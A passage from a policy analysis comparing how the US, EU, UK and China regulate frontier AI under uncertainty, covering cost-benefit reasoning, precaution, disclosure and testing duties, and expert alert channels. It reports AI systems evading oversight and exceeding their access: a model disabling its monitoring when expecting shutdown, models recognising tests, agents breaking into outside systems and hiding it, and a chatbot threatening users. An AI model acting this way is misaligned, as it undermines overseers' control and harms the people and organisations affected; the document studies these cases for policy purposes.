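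OMB's 2003 guidance emphasises spending that cannot be recovered. When some of a rule's costs are irreversible and time will reduce the uncertainty, being able to decide later has value, which economists call option value. OMB told agencies to count the loss of this value as a cost of acting now, and to consider postponing the rule for further research as a separate alternative. But it also told them to analyse carefully how delay would harm health, safety and the environment.

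In its draft of the 2023 version, OMB also used this idea to argue against waiting. It warned that delay may be especially damaging when a rule protects against irreversible harm, because a natural resource preserved today may have uses that nobody yet knows about. The Center for Growth and Opportunity (2023), a research centre at Utah State University, quoted the passage in its comments and objected that option value applies in far more than a couple of cases.

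Under the precautionary principle, the risk of irreversible harm is a reason to act now. Sunstein used option theory to reach a similar conclusion in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*. A government that knows little about the size or likelihood of an irreversible harm should give something up today to keep the ability to prevent it later, much as an investor pays for an option. Sunstein added that acting and not acting can sometimes both cause irreversible harm.

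### A rule now or a rule next year

An example with invented numbers shows when each side is right. Suppose a rule on open-weight models would cost developers $10 billion that they could never recover, and there is a 10% chance that the next generation of models is dangerous. If it is, models released in the first year will do $40 billion of harm that no later rule can undo, and without a rule another $120 billion of harm will follow. The rule would prevent any harm that had not yet happened. Researchers will know by the end of the first year whether the models are dangerous.

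With no rule at all, the expected loss is 10% of $160 billion, or $16 billion. A rule adopted now costs $10 billion, so it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. But the government could wait a year and adopt the rule only if the models prove dangerous. Waiting has an expected cost of 10% of $50 billion (the first year's harm plus the cost of the rule), or $5 billion, which is $5 billion less than adopting the rule now.

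Any one of the following changes reverses the decision.

| Change to the example | Expected cost of acting now | Expected cost of waiting a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10 billion | $5 billion |
| The first year's harm is $200 billion | $10 billion | $21 billion |
| The chance of danger is 25% | $10 billion | $12.5 billion |
| The rule costs $2 billion | $2 billion | $4.2 billion |
| Developers recover 60% of the cost if the government repeals the rule | $4.6 billion | $5 billion |
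| Researchers learn nothing during the year | $10 billion | $14 billion |

In the last row the government still doesn't know at the end of the year whether the models are dangerous, so it adopts the rule anyway and has gained nothing by waiting. If researchers will know the answer, and developers can't recover the cost, acting now is better when

chance of danger × harm done during the wait > chance of no danger × cost of the rule

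In the original example, the left side is $4 billion and the right side is $9 billion. For the million-death warning, the left side can be far larger. If waiting a year risked a million American deaths, valued at $14.2 trillion, the $10 billion rule would be worth adopting immediately if the probability of that catastrophe were above about 1 in 1,400. If the rule prevented only a tenth of such catastrophes, the probability would have to be above 1 in 143.

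### Who has to prove what

A government that has to decide before the evidence is in can err by regulating a harmless technology or by failing to regulate a dangerous one. The first error wastes the money spent on the rule and may delay the technology's benefits. The burden of proof determines which error is more likely, because the side that bears it loses when neither side can prove its case.

| | Who has to make the case | What happens if the evidence is too thin |
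|---|---|---|
| United States | The agency, that a rule's benefits justify its costs | Usually no rule |
| European Union | Authorities, that science supports the danger; then developers of very large models, that theirs should be an exception | The duties apply, but developers can still sell the model |
| United Kingdom | Officials, that the rule is good value on balance | Ministers decide |
| China | Providers of public chatbots, that their service passes the tests | The service should not launch, but an internal model needs no such proof |

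If missing a danger would do a hundred times as much harm as a needless rule, a government that wants to minimise expected losses should regulate whenever the probability of danger is above about 1%. A regulator who demanded proof that the danger was more likely than not would fail to act on far too many real dangers. That standard would be sensible if the two harms were about equal.

The harms of too much regulation and too little are not equally visible to governments. Patients who die because a rule delayed a useful drug rarely know it, but everyone would notice an AI-assisted epidemic, so regulators have a reason to be too cautious. Lobbying can push them the other way, because companies know exactly what a rule costs them, while the future victims of a catastrophe don't know who they are.

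### Does precaution forbid everything?

In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein (2002) makes the best-known argument against precaution, that it gives governments no guidance on what to do. He is criticizing strong versions of the precautionary principle, which require regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. One such version is the 1998 Wingspread Declaration, in which environmentalists put the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity.

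Sunstein objects that regulation creates possible risks too, so a strong precautionary principle forbids both acting and doing nothing. His example is the limit on arsenic in drinking water, which the US government was debating at the time. In the worst case, the old limit might have been killing over 100 people a year. Each year, a stricter limit would cost more than $200 million and might save as few as six people. Richer people tend to be healthier, and one disputed estimate is that every $7 million of regulatory cost causes one death by making people poorer. On that estimate, the stricter limit might kill almost 30 people a year. A principle that forbids every possible risk would therefore rule out both limits.

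Sunstein also pointed to "opportunity benefits", the good that a product would have done if regulators had not held it back. Long testing protects patients from bad drugs but also delays good ones. The same could be true of frontier AI. If a model would help doctors save 10,000 lives a year, a three-month delay would mean 2,500 more deaths. A 1-in-400 chance of a catastrophe that kills a million people has the same expected death toll, so a delay that removed a smaller risk than that would do more harm than good. *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) quotes Wilbur Wright's remark that people who want perfect safety should "sit on a fence and watch the birds", and argues that inaction does real harm, though the harm is hard to quantify.

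This objection mostly doesn't apply to EU law, which uses a weaker, proportionate version of the principle that requires officials to weigh the drawbacks of acting too. Sunstein called weak versions "unobjectionable", so quoting this article against the AI Act's testing duties misuses it. The article would be a much better argument against banning the training of new models until someone proves them safe. Nobody knows how to prove that, and the ban would hold back all the models' benefits in the meantime.

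Defenders of precaution also reply that the risks of acting and of not acting are often unequal. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Wall Street Journal Editorial Revives the Sport of Precaution Bashing* gives the example of offshore oil. Replacing it with nuclear power would exchange one danger for another, but using less energy would avoid some drilling at no appreciable risk. A quick check of whether a model can help make a pathogen is more like saving energy, while a long licensing process is more like switching to nuclear power, because it has dangers of its own. An essay in Lawfare goes further and argues for regulating AI now rather than "merely waiting for the costs and benefits to become more easily quantifiable", though it relies on maximin (choosing the option with the least bad worst case), which can justify almost any expense.

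### Rules for uses instead of models

Lawmakers can also avoid regulating something harmless by regulating only the uses where harm could occur. *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, recommends rules for specific applications over a single general law. It argues that lawmakers took their methods of managing AI risk from the precautionary principle and designed them for an earlier kind of AI, which found patterns in large datasets. It also argues that those methods suit large language models badly.

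The case for regulating AI by use is strong for ordinary harms. A medical regulator knows the harm a wrong diagnosis can do and can demand evidence about one diagnostic tool without delaying a model that writes computer code. The regulator can also correct the rule as cases come in, and a mistake in the rule affects only that use.

Regulating AI by application works less well for the warning of a million deaths. Someone trying to make a biological weapon won't apply for approval, and an AI system may escape its developer's control before anyone has sold it for any use. For those dangers, somebody has to examine the model itself. Rules for applications and rules for models can coexist, as they do in the EU's AI Act.

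### The quarrel over evidence-based policy

In September 2024 Gavin Newsom, California's governor, vetoed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophic harm from the largest models. He accepted the need for guardrails but objected that the bill was not informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities" (quoted in Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). That autumn, seventeen academics led by Rishi Bommasani of Stanford argued that governments should hold evidence of the risks to a high standard before adopting "highly committal" policies.

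Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that waiting for evidence may prevent a government from getting any. Companies choose what to reveal. Microsoft, for instance, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Researchers also study what is easy to measure. Past success is poor evidence about unprecedented failures. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, completed nine missions before it broke apart after launch in 1986.

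They also warn that industries have used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. In 1965, a year after the US Surgeon General formally linked smoking to lung cancer, a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". Tobacco companies' own research had also confirmed the harm.

The tobacco story supports disclosure much better than it supports bans, because the evidence existed and a duty to publish would have revealed it. With AI catastrophe, perhaps nobody has decisive evidence, not even the developers. Climate change is a closer parallel, because scientists predicted the damage before they could observe it. But they based their predictions on a physical theory, and Kapoor and Narayanan say AI forecasters lack one.

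Casper and colleagues ask for less than the tobacco comparison suggests. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, while a nutrition label requirement is a process rule. They concede that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly.

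They list 15 such measures, including registering frontier models, having outsiders assess the risks, documenting how to shut a system down, protecting whistleblowers and reporting incidents. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine and China three. The United States and Britain had each fully adopted one, a government institute to study AI. California and New York have since passed laws that require several of the others.

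Newsom had meanwhile asked three academics to lead a working group on frontier AI. Several of the seventeen joined it, and Bommasani was one of its lead writers. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) took no position on any bill, but they counted simulations, adversarial tests and historical comparisons as evidence, as well as observed harm. They noted that people can predict that a nuclear weapon would do great damage without watching one explode.

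They also warned that the chance to regulate cheaply may not last. The internet's designers built it for a small community of users who trusted one another. In 1988 a student's experimental program spread out of control and compromised 5% to 10% of all connected machines within a day. Researchers had known of such weaknesses for years, but by the time the network became commercial, the weaknesses were built in and expensive to remove. Early technical choices, like spending and harm, can therefore be hard to reverse. This does not automatically favour early rules, because a bad rule can become entrenched in the same way.

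The two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Both want governments to require more disclosure now, and neither calls for an immediate ban on frontier models. They differ more over "marginal risk", the danger that AI adds beyond older tools such as search engines. Bommasani and colleagues want policymakers to concentrate on it. Casper and colleagues point out that Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, has used the same idea to argue that governments should hold off on new rules until they understand marginal risk. It is worth measuring, but making rules wait for the measurement brings back the original problem, because outsiders often can't measure it without access that only a rule would guarantee.

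### Duties that produce the missing evidence

The invented example shows what such a rule could be worth. Suppose that without a duty to test, researchers have only a 20% chance of learning within a year whether the models are dangerous. The expected cost of waiting is then $12.2 billion, so the government should act now and spend $10 billion. If a testing duty that costs $500 million raises that chance to 90%, the expected cost of waiting falls to $6.4 billion, including the tests. The government should then wait, which saves an expected $3.6 billion compared with acting now.

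Disclosure costs AI companies less than any other duty. The US Commerce Department's abandoned reporting rule would have cost them very little, and Bommasani and colleagues note that companies already produce much of the information for their own use. Disclosure rules could also reveal much that companies don't yet publish. On a 2024 transparency index, major developers scored an average of 31% for explaining how they reduce risks and 15% for reporting their models' effects after release.

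Disclosure cannot reveal a danger that nobody has looked for, and a company may prefer not to look. Lawyers commonly advise firms against putting dangers in writing, because an opponent could use the document in court. Casper and colleagues would therefore require developers to document their risks and let courts compare each developer's practices with its competitors'. California's SB 53 is milder. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called it "very light-touch" and described it as an attempt to carry out the working group's recommendations.

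Testing costs more because developers pay for staff and computing time, and a slow test delays the release. But it can show officials behaviour that no accident has yet revealed, and how often it occurs. For example, OpenAI's o1 model tried to disable its monitoring in 5% of test runs when it had reason to expect a shutdown. However, models can often detect that they are being tested, so a good result may show only how a model behaves during a test.

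Outside researchers could find problems that a developer's own staff miss, but this research requires trying to defeat safeguards, which many companies' terms of service forbid. In 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates asked for legal protection for this work. Such protection would place very little burden on the public, though developers would have to handle more reports of flaws, some of them wrong.

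Incident reporting costs a company little until something goes wrong. Most of the expense falls on the government, which has to read and investigate the reports. A comparable American system for reporting cyberattacks is estimated to cost the government billions of dollars over ten years. Bommasani and colleagues expect the benefits to exceed the costs, and suggest starting with a short list of serious harms so that important reports aren't lost among trivial ones. They would make reporting compulsory for developers and voluntary for users.

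Reports of real events, such as the escapes Bengio described to the Security Council, can correct for the unreliability of tests that models have learned to recognise. But reports can also mislead if they leave incidents out. Doctors under-report bad reactions to vaccines even where the law requires them to report, and AI developers have more to lose by reporting than doctors do. The US aviation authorities address under-reporting by letting people report safety problems confidentially. Even perfect reporting can't provide evidence of a new kind of disaster until the first one happens or nearly happens.

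A rule with a capability trigger is meant to avoid that delay. It works like the risk tiers in the EU's Code of Practice, except that legislators, not companies, decide in advance which abilities require which safeguards. Someone who doubts that models will ever reach the trigger can still accept such a rule, because if they are right, it will require only testing.

Suppose that, instead of waiting a year, the government in the example uses a trigger based on tests that cost $500 million. If the tests were perfect, developers would pay the $10 billion only when the models were dangerous, and would pay it before release. The expected cost would be $1.5 billion, compared with $5 billion for waiting. If the tests missed the danger a fifth of the time and raised a false alarm a tenth of the time, the expected cost would rise to $3.2 billion, still less than waiting. If they missed it half the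 time and raised a false alarm a fifth of the time, the expected cost would be $5.3 billion, slightly more than waiting.

Before training a model, developers can estimate how much computing power the training will use, but they can measure the model's abilities only after training and its effects on society only after release. A rule triggered by a model's abilities therefore cannot make a developer secure its computers before training begins. A compute threshold is better for that purpose, even though it will cover some harmless models. Casper and colleagues consider a little unnecessary paperwork a negligible drawback. They are probably right if the rule requires only paperwork, but such a crude measure would be much harder to defend if crossing the threshold meant a ban.

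## Whose warning counts as evidence?

A rule that applies once a model reaches a certain capability works only if officials accept somebody's judgement that the model has reached it. In September 2026 all four governments received one such judgement at the same time. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a UN body of 40 experts, published *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), which announced a study of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test that summer.

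The experts found that a real system had a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it to do so. They partly blamed neglect of basic cybersecurity, but they worried more that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. They did not predict a severe loss of control, but they did not take that uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable.

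The brief binds no government, so any effect it has must come through official channels such as these.

| Channel | Who picks the experts | Is the advice public? | Must anyone answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act scientific panel | The Commission, after an open call | Yes, apart from confidential material | The AI Office, if the panel issues a formal alert |
| US: comments on a proposed rule | Nobody; anyone may write | Yes | The agency, if the point is significant |
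| US: peer review of an agency's science | Usually the agency | Yes, for influential work | The agency, in writing, for the most influential work |
| US: federal AI testing centre | The Commerce Department | Mostly not since mid-2026 | No |
| UK: AI Security Institute (AISI) | The government, which employs them | In part | No |
| UK: chief scientific adviser and emergency committee | The government | Usually, sometimes late | Ministers should explain why they reject it |
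| China: CnAISDA, the AI safety network | Unclear | In part | No |
| China: lecturers to the Politburo | Party offices | Rarely | No |

### Brussels: the qualified alert

The AI Act gives expert warnings a legal form, the "qualified alert". Article 68 sets up a scientific panel to advise the AI Office. Article 90 allows the panel to issue an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The panel must identify a contact at the developer and explain the facts and its reasons.

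The UN brief would not qualify as it stands, because much of it is about how companies train agents in general. The panel would have to turn it into a case about a particular model. But "reason to suspect" is a lower standard than the scientific support the judges in *Pfizer* required for a ban. The lower standard makes sense because an alert only starts an inquiry.

An alert needs the votes of 31 of the panel's 60 members. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) then gives the AI Office two weeks to decide whether to demand documents (Article 91), evaluate the model (Article 92) or request measures from the developer (Article 93), which can include withdrawing the model. The two weeks begin only when the alert is complete, and the office can delay that by asking for more information. If the office decides to do nothing, it closes the alert, and the regulation does not require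 it to say why. However, it must give the panel reasons if it refuses a request from a third of the members to obtain information from a developer.

Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission would rely on alerts during the year from August 2025, before it gained full powers to investigate. But it did not appoint the panel until June 1, 2026, so nobody could issue an alert for the first ten months of that year. The Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, an account of a meeting on November 23, mentions no alert.

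The panel has had some influence without one. On October 9 it met Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, to discuss loss of control. It then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had also entered outside systems. The office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, including whether the EU was affected and what the companies had changed since. Virkkunen said at the meeting that the first requests had already gone out, so the panel probably influenced the content of the requests more than the decision to send them.

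It is unclear how much the office can do with the answers. Lawyers quoted in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) think the Act's research exemption covers incidents during testing. Even so, Bloomberg reported in early December that formal cases against both companies could open within weeks, according to *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026).

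### Washington: comments, peer review and a testing centre

If the Commerce Department proposed its testing rule, the UN experts could submit their brief as a public comment. A court may strike down a rule if the agency ignored a significant comment, so officials would have to respond to the brief's argument. This gives outsiders a strong right to an answer, but only if an agency has proposed a rule.

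Outsiders can also petition an agency to make a rule. In 1999 a group of organisations asked the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The EPA refused, partly because the science was uncertain. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court held that the agency could not rely on uncertainty unless it was so profound that it prevented a reasoned judgement. The precedent is of limited use to people worried about AI because the court was applying the Clean Air Act, and no comparable statute covers frontier models.

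An agency that adopts a warning as its own must meet further standards. The Information Quality Act of 2000 lets people ask an agency to correct information it has published. Under OMB's 2004 peer review bulletin, agencies must have specialists check influential scientific information before releasing it. For the most influential assessments, including those that could affect the economy by more than $500 million in a year, the agency must also publish a written response to the reviewers, though it does not have to agree with them. OMB responded to the nine reviewers of its draft Circular A-4 but, according to Blomquist, ignored most of what they said about discounting.

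A 2025 executive order on "gold standard science" makes it harder for US agencies to use claims of catastrophic risk. It tells them to avoid relying on highly unlikely and overly precautionary scenarios unless the law requires it or the scenarios are otherwise pertinent. An official could still cite loss of control to support an AI rule, but would have to argue that it is pertinent.

When studies can't settle a question, agencies can use formal expert elicitation to turn opinion into numbers. In 2006 the EPA commissioned separate interviews with 12 specialists about how much fine particles in the air raise death rates, and used their answers in its analysis of a new air-quality standard. The specialists could draw on large studies of real deaths. AI experts have no such studies, so the same procedure would record their disagreement more carefully without resolving it.

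Evidence from tests reaches the government most directly through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the administration recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release, as announced in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models, according to Digital Policy Alert. Companies take part voluntarily.

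A month later the administration reportedly told the centre to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao (2026), *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). In August Congress began asking why. The same month the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing frontier models but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. This secrecy means outsiders can't check whether a worrying result changed anything, although it is sensible to keep a test secret if it reveals how to make a weapon.

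The centre is also weak. An Associated Press investigation, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), found that it had no permanent director and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Officials there had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings, while others think being close to the president could bring it more influence and money. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee voted in June to put the centre into law, which would make it harder for a president to close.

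President Trump has asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, whose members he appoints, for a report on AI risks. If the council publishes it, a 1972 law gives the president a year to tell Congress what he proposes to do or why he will do nothing, which is a firmer duty to respond than British ministers have. Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, by contrast, has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026).

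### London: advisers inside government

A British minister who read the UN brief would probably ask AISI whether the brief was right. AISI publishes some of its test results and gives others to ministers in private. When ministers founded the institute in 2023, they said it would not be a regulator.

Government testing has so far had its clearest effect on companies. In September 2025 OpenAI said that the UK AI Security Institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and that some of these had led to fixes. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found two security flaws in one of OpenAI's agents, which the company said it fixed within one business day. Developers can act on such advice quickly because they don't have to wait for a law, but they can also ignore it if they disagree.

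AISI gives ministers their best evidence about frontier AI, but it is also one of their reasons for not regulating the technology, because officials fear that regulation could end the institute's early access to American models. Officials can have this fear without any threat from companies, as long as they know that access is voluntary.

Warnings can also reach ministers through the UK government's chief scientific adviser. In an emergency, the adviser usually chairs the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which brings in outside researchers. Under principles that the government adopted in 2010, ministers should publicly explain their reasons when they reject scientific advice. The principles followed a row over the home secretary's decision to dismiss David Nutt as chair of the drugs advisory council after he criticised government policy.

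The Covid-19 pandemic showed how much these principles can achieve. On September 21, 2020, SAGE included a short lockdown in a list of measures for ministers to consider introducing immediately. Ministers announced milder measures the next day and published SAGE's minutes three weeks later. England went into lockdown on November 5. Ministers could fairly say that they had to consider jobs and schooling as well as infections. SAGE's advice did not change the September decision, but its publication let people see that ministers had gone against it.

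### Beijing: authorised experts

China's counterpart to these institutes is CnAISDA, launched in February 2025. Singer, Elmgren and Guest found in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers* (2025) that it is a coalition of existing institutions that mainly represents China abroad. It does not test models itself, though some of its members do. Its relationship with the government is ambiguous, and its listed address and telephone number are at Tsinghua University.

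The organisation matters less than the people involved, who include Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs; Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour; and Xue Lan, who advises the State Council. Chinese scholars can send confidential reports to leaders, and a leader's written comment on a report can prompt ministries to act. If no leader comments, the scholar has no right to an answer.

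Experts also lecture at Politburo study sessions. Zheng Nanning, a computer scientist at Xi'an Jiaotong University, lectured at the session on AI in April 2025. State media reported Xi Jinping's remarks about unprecedented risks in some detail but said little about the lecture. Singer and colleagues thought the speech suggested that CnAISDA's members might be influencing the leadership. They may be right, but Xi could also have taken the idea from the lecturer, from his own staff or from abroad. Singer and colleagues also found that, by June 2025, CnAISDA had not used its standing to produce rigorous safety evaluations of Chinese frontier models.

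The early days of Covid-19 show how much the channel for a warning can matter. On December 30, 2019, Li Wenliang, a doctor in Wuhan, warned colleagues in a private chat about a disease resembling SARS. Police reprimanded him four days later. On January 20, Zhong Nanshan, who led a team of experts sent by the national health authorities, said on state television that the disease was spreading between people, and the government sealed off Wuhan within three days. The comparison is not exact because Zhong had more evidence than Li, but he also had permission to speak. Official investigators later called the reprimand improper.

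The UN brief may therefore be taken more seriously in Beijing than a similar warning from an American company. Singer and colleagues say China has traditionally preferred the UN as a venue for international discussions. An adviser can also cite a UN panel without appearing to repeat a foreign competitor's claims.

### Civic epistemology

Sheila Jasanoff, a Harvard scholar of science and politics, argues that the same claim can convince one government and not another because each political culture has its own settled habits for testing claims before using them in public decisions. In *Designs on Nature* (2005), a comparison of biotechnology policy in the United States, Britain and Germany, she calls these habits "civic epistemology". They govern who may speak, what counts as a demonstration, what makes somebody an expert and how much outsiders can see.

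In Jasanoff's account, Americans distrust an expert's claim until it has survived open conflict between opposing interests. They prefer the evidence to be in numbers, and the conflict sometimes takes place in court. The British put more trust in people with experience and a record of public service, and like evidence that others can see for themselves. Germans rely on committees that represent the recognised interests, and treat what the members agree on as reasonable.

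Much of Jasanoff's account fits these institutions. American rules on comments and peer review are written on the assumption that somebody will attack the agency's science. AISI depends on trust between insiders, and its tests are the kind of practical demonstration that Jasanoff would expect to persuade British ministers. The EU panel partly resembles the German approach, with seats spread across countries and a majority vote. But the EU also publishes each member's declaration of interests, which suggests a more American level of distrust.

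CAISSI fits Jasanoff's theory badly. A culture that tests knowledge through open conflict should publish its government's test results, but the administration stopped doing so within weeks of expanding the testing. Jasanoff's defenders could point out that Congress and outside critics objected at once, as people in a distrustful culture should. That reply is fair, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because it treats both publication and protests against ending it as support.

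The theory is also of little help with China, which Jasanoff did not include in her comparison. The treatment of Li and Zhong suggests that official standing matters a great deal there, but one emergency is weak evidence about a whole political culture. Civic epistemology is more useful for predicting how people will attack a warning than for predicting whether a government will act on it. In Britain, critics are likely to say that the experts are outsiders with no practical experience, and in the United States that they have not shown their data.

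### How much each kind of evidence should count

An official can weigh different kinds of evidence by asking how much likelier each would be if the danger were real:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the danger is real ÷ chance of it if not)

Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that current training methods produce agents that knowingly break safety rules and hide it. The table uses invented numbers to show how far each piece of evidence, on its own, should raise that estimate.

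| Evidence | Chance of seeing it if the danger is real | Chance if it is not | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chief executive warns of the danger | 80% | 60% | 13% |
| A panel of independent experts warns of it | 70% | 35% | 18% |
| Government testers observe similar behaviour in a laboratory | 60% | 20% | 25% |
| A company admits that its agents hacked an outside organisation | 50% | 5% | 53% |

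The admission is much stronger evidence than the chief executive's warning. The executive might well give the warning whether or not it was true, but the admission is embarrassing, and a company would be unlikely to make it if nothing had happened. Even so, the incident may show that agents can break rules without showing that they could kill a million people or resist a determined effort to stop them.

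Governments' behaviour in 2026 roughly follows this order. Researchers had reported deception in laboratory tests for years, but the EU sent its requests and President Trump asked companies for "tremendous self-policing" only after agents had reached real systems.

Officials can also count the same opinion twice. If a second, fully independent panel gave the same warning, the estimate would rise from 18% to 31%. But Yoshua Bengio co-chairs the UN panel, sits on the EU panel and helped write the EU's Code of Practice. He may well be right, and other members may have reached their views separately. Still, an alert from the EU panel that relied on the UN brief would add much less than a second independent investigation.

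### Witnesses with a stake in the rules

Some of the most prominent warnings come from people who sell the technology. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for a pause so that safety research can catch up, and that Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have backed the idea. Saying that a product could end civilisation also implies that it is powerful, and critics suspect that such companies want rules that smaller rivals can't afford, or a pause that would preserve their lead in the market.

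Funders can have mixed interests too. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has funded much of the research on catastrophic AI risk, and its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict rules on AI, publishes a widely read newsletter on the EU's AI Act. Industry also funds critics of the rules, including Ebers. If officials ignored everyone with a stake, they would have few people left to consult.

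The argument for counting developers' warnings is that developers hold the most relevant evidence. Outsiders cannot run an unreleased model or read internal records of a model's escape unless the developer lets them. Companies also sometimes warn against their own interest, since a pause would reduce their sales and admitting a break-in could expose them to lawsuits. The suspicion that they want to burden smaller rivals with regulation is weaker when a rule exempts small developers, as the strictest parts of California's SB 53 do.

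Both sides have a point. A company's opinion about how much regulation the world needs deserves little extra weight, but its test logs and incident records deserve a great deal, provided somebody can check that they are complete. Drug regulators similarly rely on trials that manufacturers pay for, but they demand the data and inspect the sites.

The EU has begun to do the same. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin. The Office still gets most of its information from companies. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that several civil society groups urged EU leaders in November to build the capacity to verify developers' claims about computing power and test results. The Future of Life Institute publishes the newsletter, but the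 proposal is sound whoever makes it, because checking would expose exaggerated warnings as well as false reassurance.

The rules for the EU panel similarly separate giving evidence from judging it. Experts may not work for a developer during their term, or have a contract with one that could compromise their independence. Former employees may serve, and the European Commission lists two former OpenAI employees, Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, among the members. Excluding former employees would have made the panel look more independent, but would also have removed people who know from experience what a developer's records should contain.

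## Do regulatory traditions or politics explain the different responses?

Officials in all four capitals could read the UN experts' brief on loss of control in September 2026, but no two governments have dealt with the danger in the same way. One possible reason is regulatory tradition. A government may treat a new hazard the way its officials and judges learned to treat older ones. The EU, for example, may take precautions with AI because it took them with antibiotics. The other possible reason is politics, including who won the last election, where the AI companies are based and which rival country a government fears.

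A regulatory tradition should survive a change of government and lead regulators to treat AI much as they treat chemicals, food or medicines. If politics matters more, policy should change when a government's members or interests change, even if its official tests for new rules stay the same. These explanations are hard to separate because politicians also write the tests. When the politics and the tests change at about the same time, it helps to know which changed first.

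### Is Europe really more cautious?

David Vogel, a political scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that the EU has regulated risks more strictly than the United States since about 1990. In *The Politics of Precaution* (2012), a summary of his book in The Regulatory Review, he writes that American rules on pesticides, car emissions, new drugs and ozone-depleting chemicals were usually stricter than European ones between 1960 and 1990. After 1990 the EU adopted the stricter rules, including bans on hormones in beef and antibiotics in animal feed, restrictions on genetically modified crops, and a comprehensive law on chemical safety.

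Vogel gives three causes. First, public alarm about new risks grew stronger in Europe than in the United States. Second, American politicians split along party lines over regulation, while European parties of the left and right often continued to support it. Third, Americans came to demand strict risk assessment to avoid regulating harmless things, while Europeans adopted the precautionary principle after a run of failures that many people blamed on weak rules. Only the third cause concerns how officials judge risks, and on Vogel's account the European approach is a fairly recent tradition.

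Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, doubts that the two sides changed places at all. He and his co-editors of *The Reality of Precaution* (2011) thought that scholars had drawn large conclusions from a few famous cases. Their book includes a statistical comparison, and *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States* (Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues, 2005) describes it in detail. The researchers collected nearly 12,000 entries from 403 published lists of risks. They removed unsuitable entries, such as the risk that a friend does not appreciate a gift, and merged duplicates. From the remaining 2,878 risks, they drew 100 at random.

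For each risk and each year from 1970 to 2004, the researchers judged whether Europe or the United States had the stricter rule. They scored the year +1 if Europe did, −1 if the United States did, and zero if the two tied or the case was unclear. The side that acted first therefore counted as stricter every year until the other caught up. "Europe" could mean the EU or the strictest country the researchers could find, and an American state could count as well as the federal government. Two researchers scored each risk separately, then agreed on a joint score and weighted it by how confident they were.

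The average over all 100 risks and 35 years was very close to zero. Between the first five years and the last five, the yearly average moved towards Europe by 0.06 with the confidence weights and 0.12 without them. Those shifts are equivalent to 3% and 6% of the risks, respectively, switching from stricter American rules to stricter European ones while nothing else changed.

| Pattern from 1970 to 2004 | Risks out of 100 |
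|---|---|
| Equally strict throughout | 33 |
| Europe stricter throughout | 11 |
| United States stricter throughout | 9 |
| Shift towards greater European caution | 21 |
| Shift towards greater American caution | 14 |
| Back and forth, or some other complex pattern | 12 |

Only five of the 21 shifts towards Europe were full reversals of the kind Vogel describes, in which the United States began stricter than Europe and ended laxer.

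Hammitt and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in their study. They found no information on 12 of the risks and scored these as ties. They compared the rules that governments announced without checking enforcement, and they counted every risk equally, regardless of how many people it kills. Vogel and another reviewer, Adam Burgess, suggested that a sample weighted by importance would show a larger shift towards Europe.

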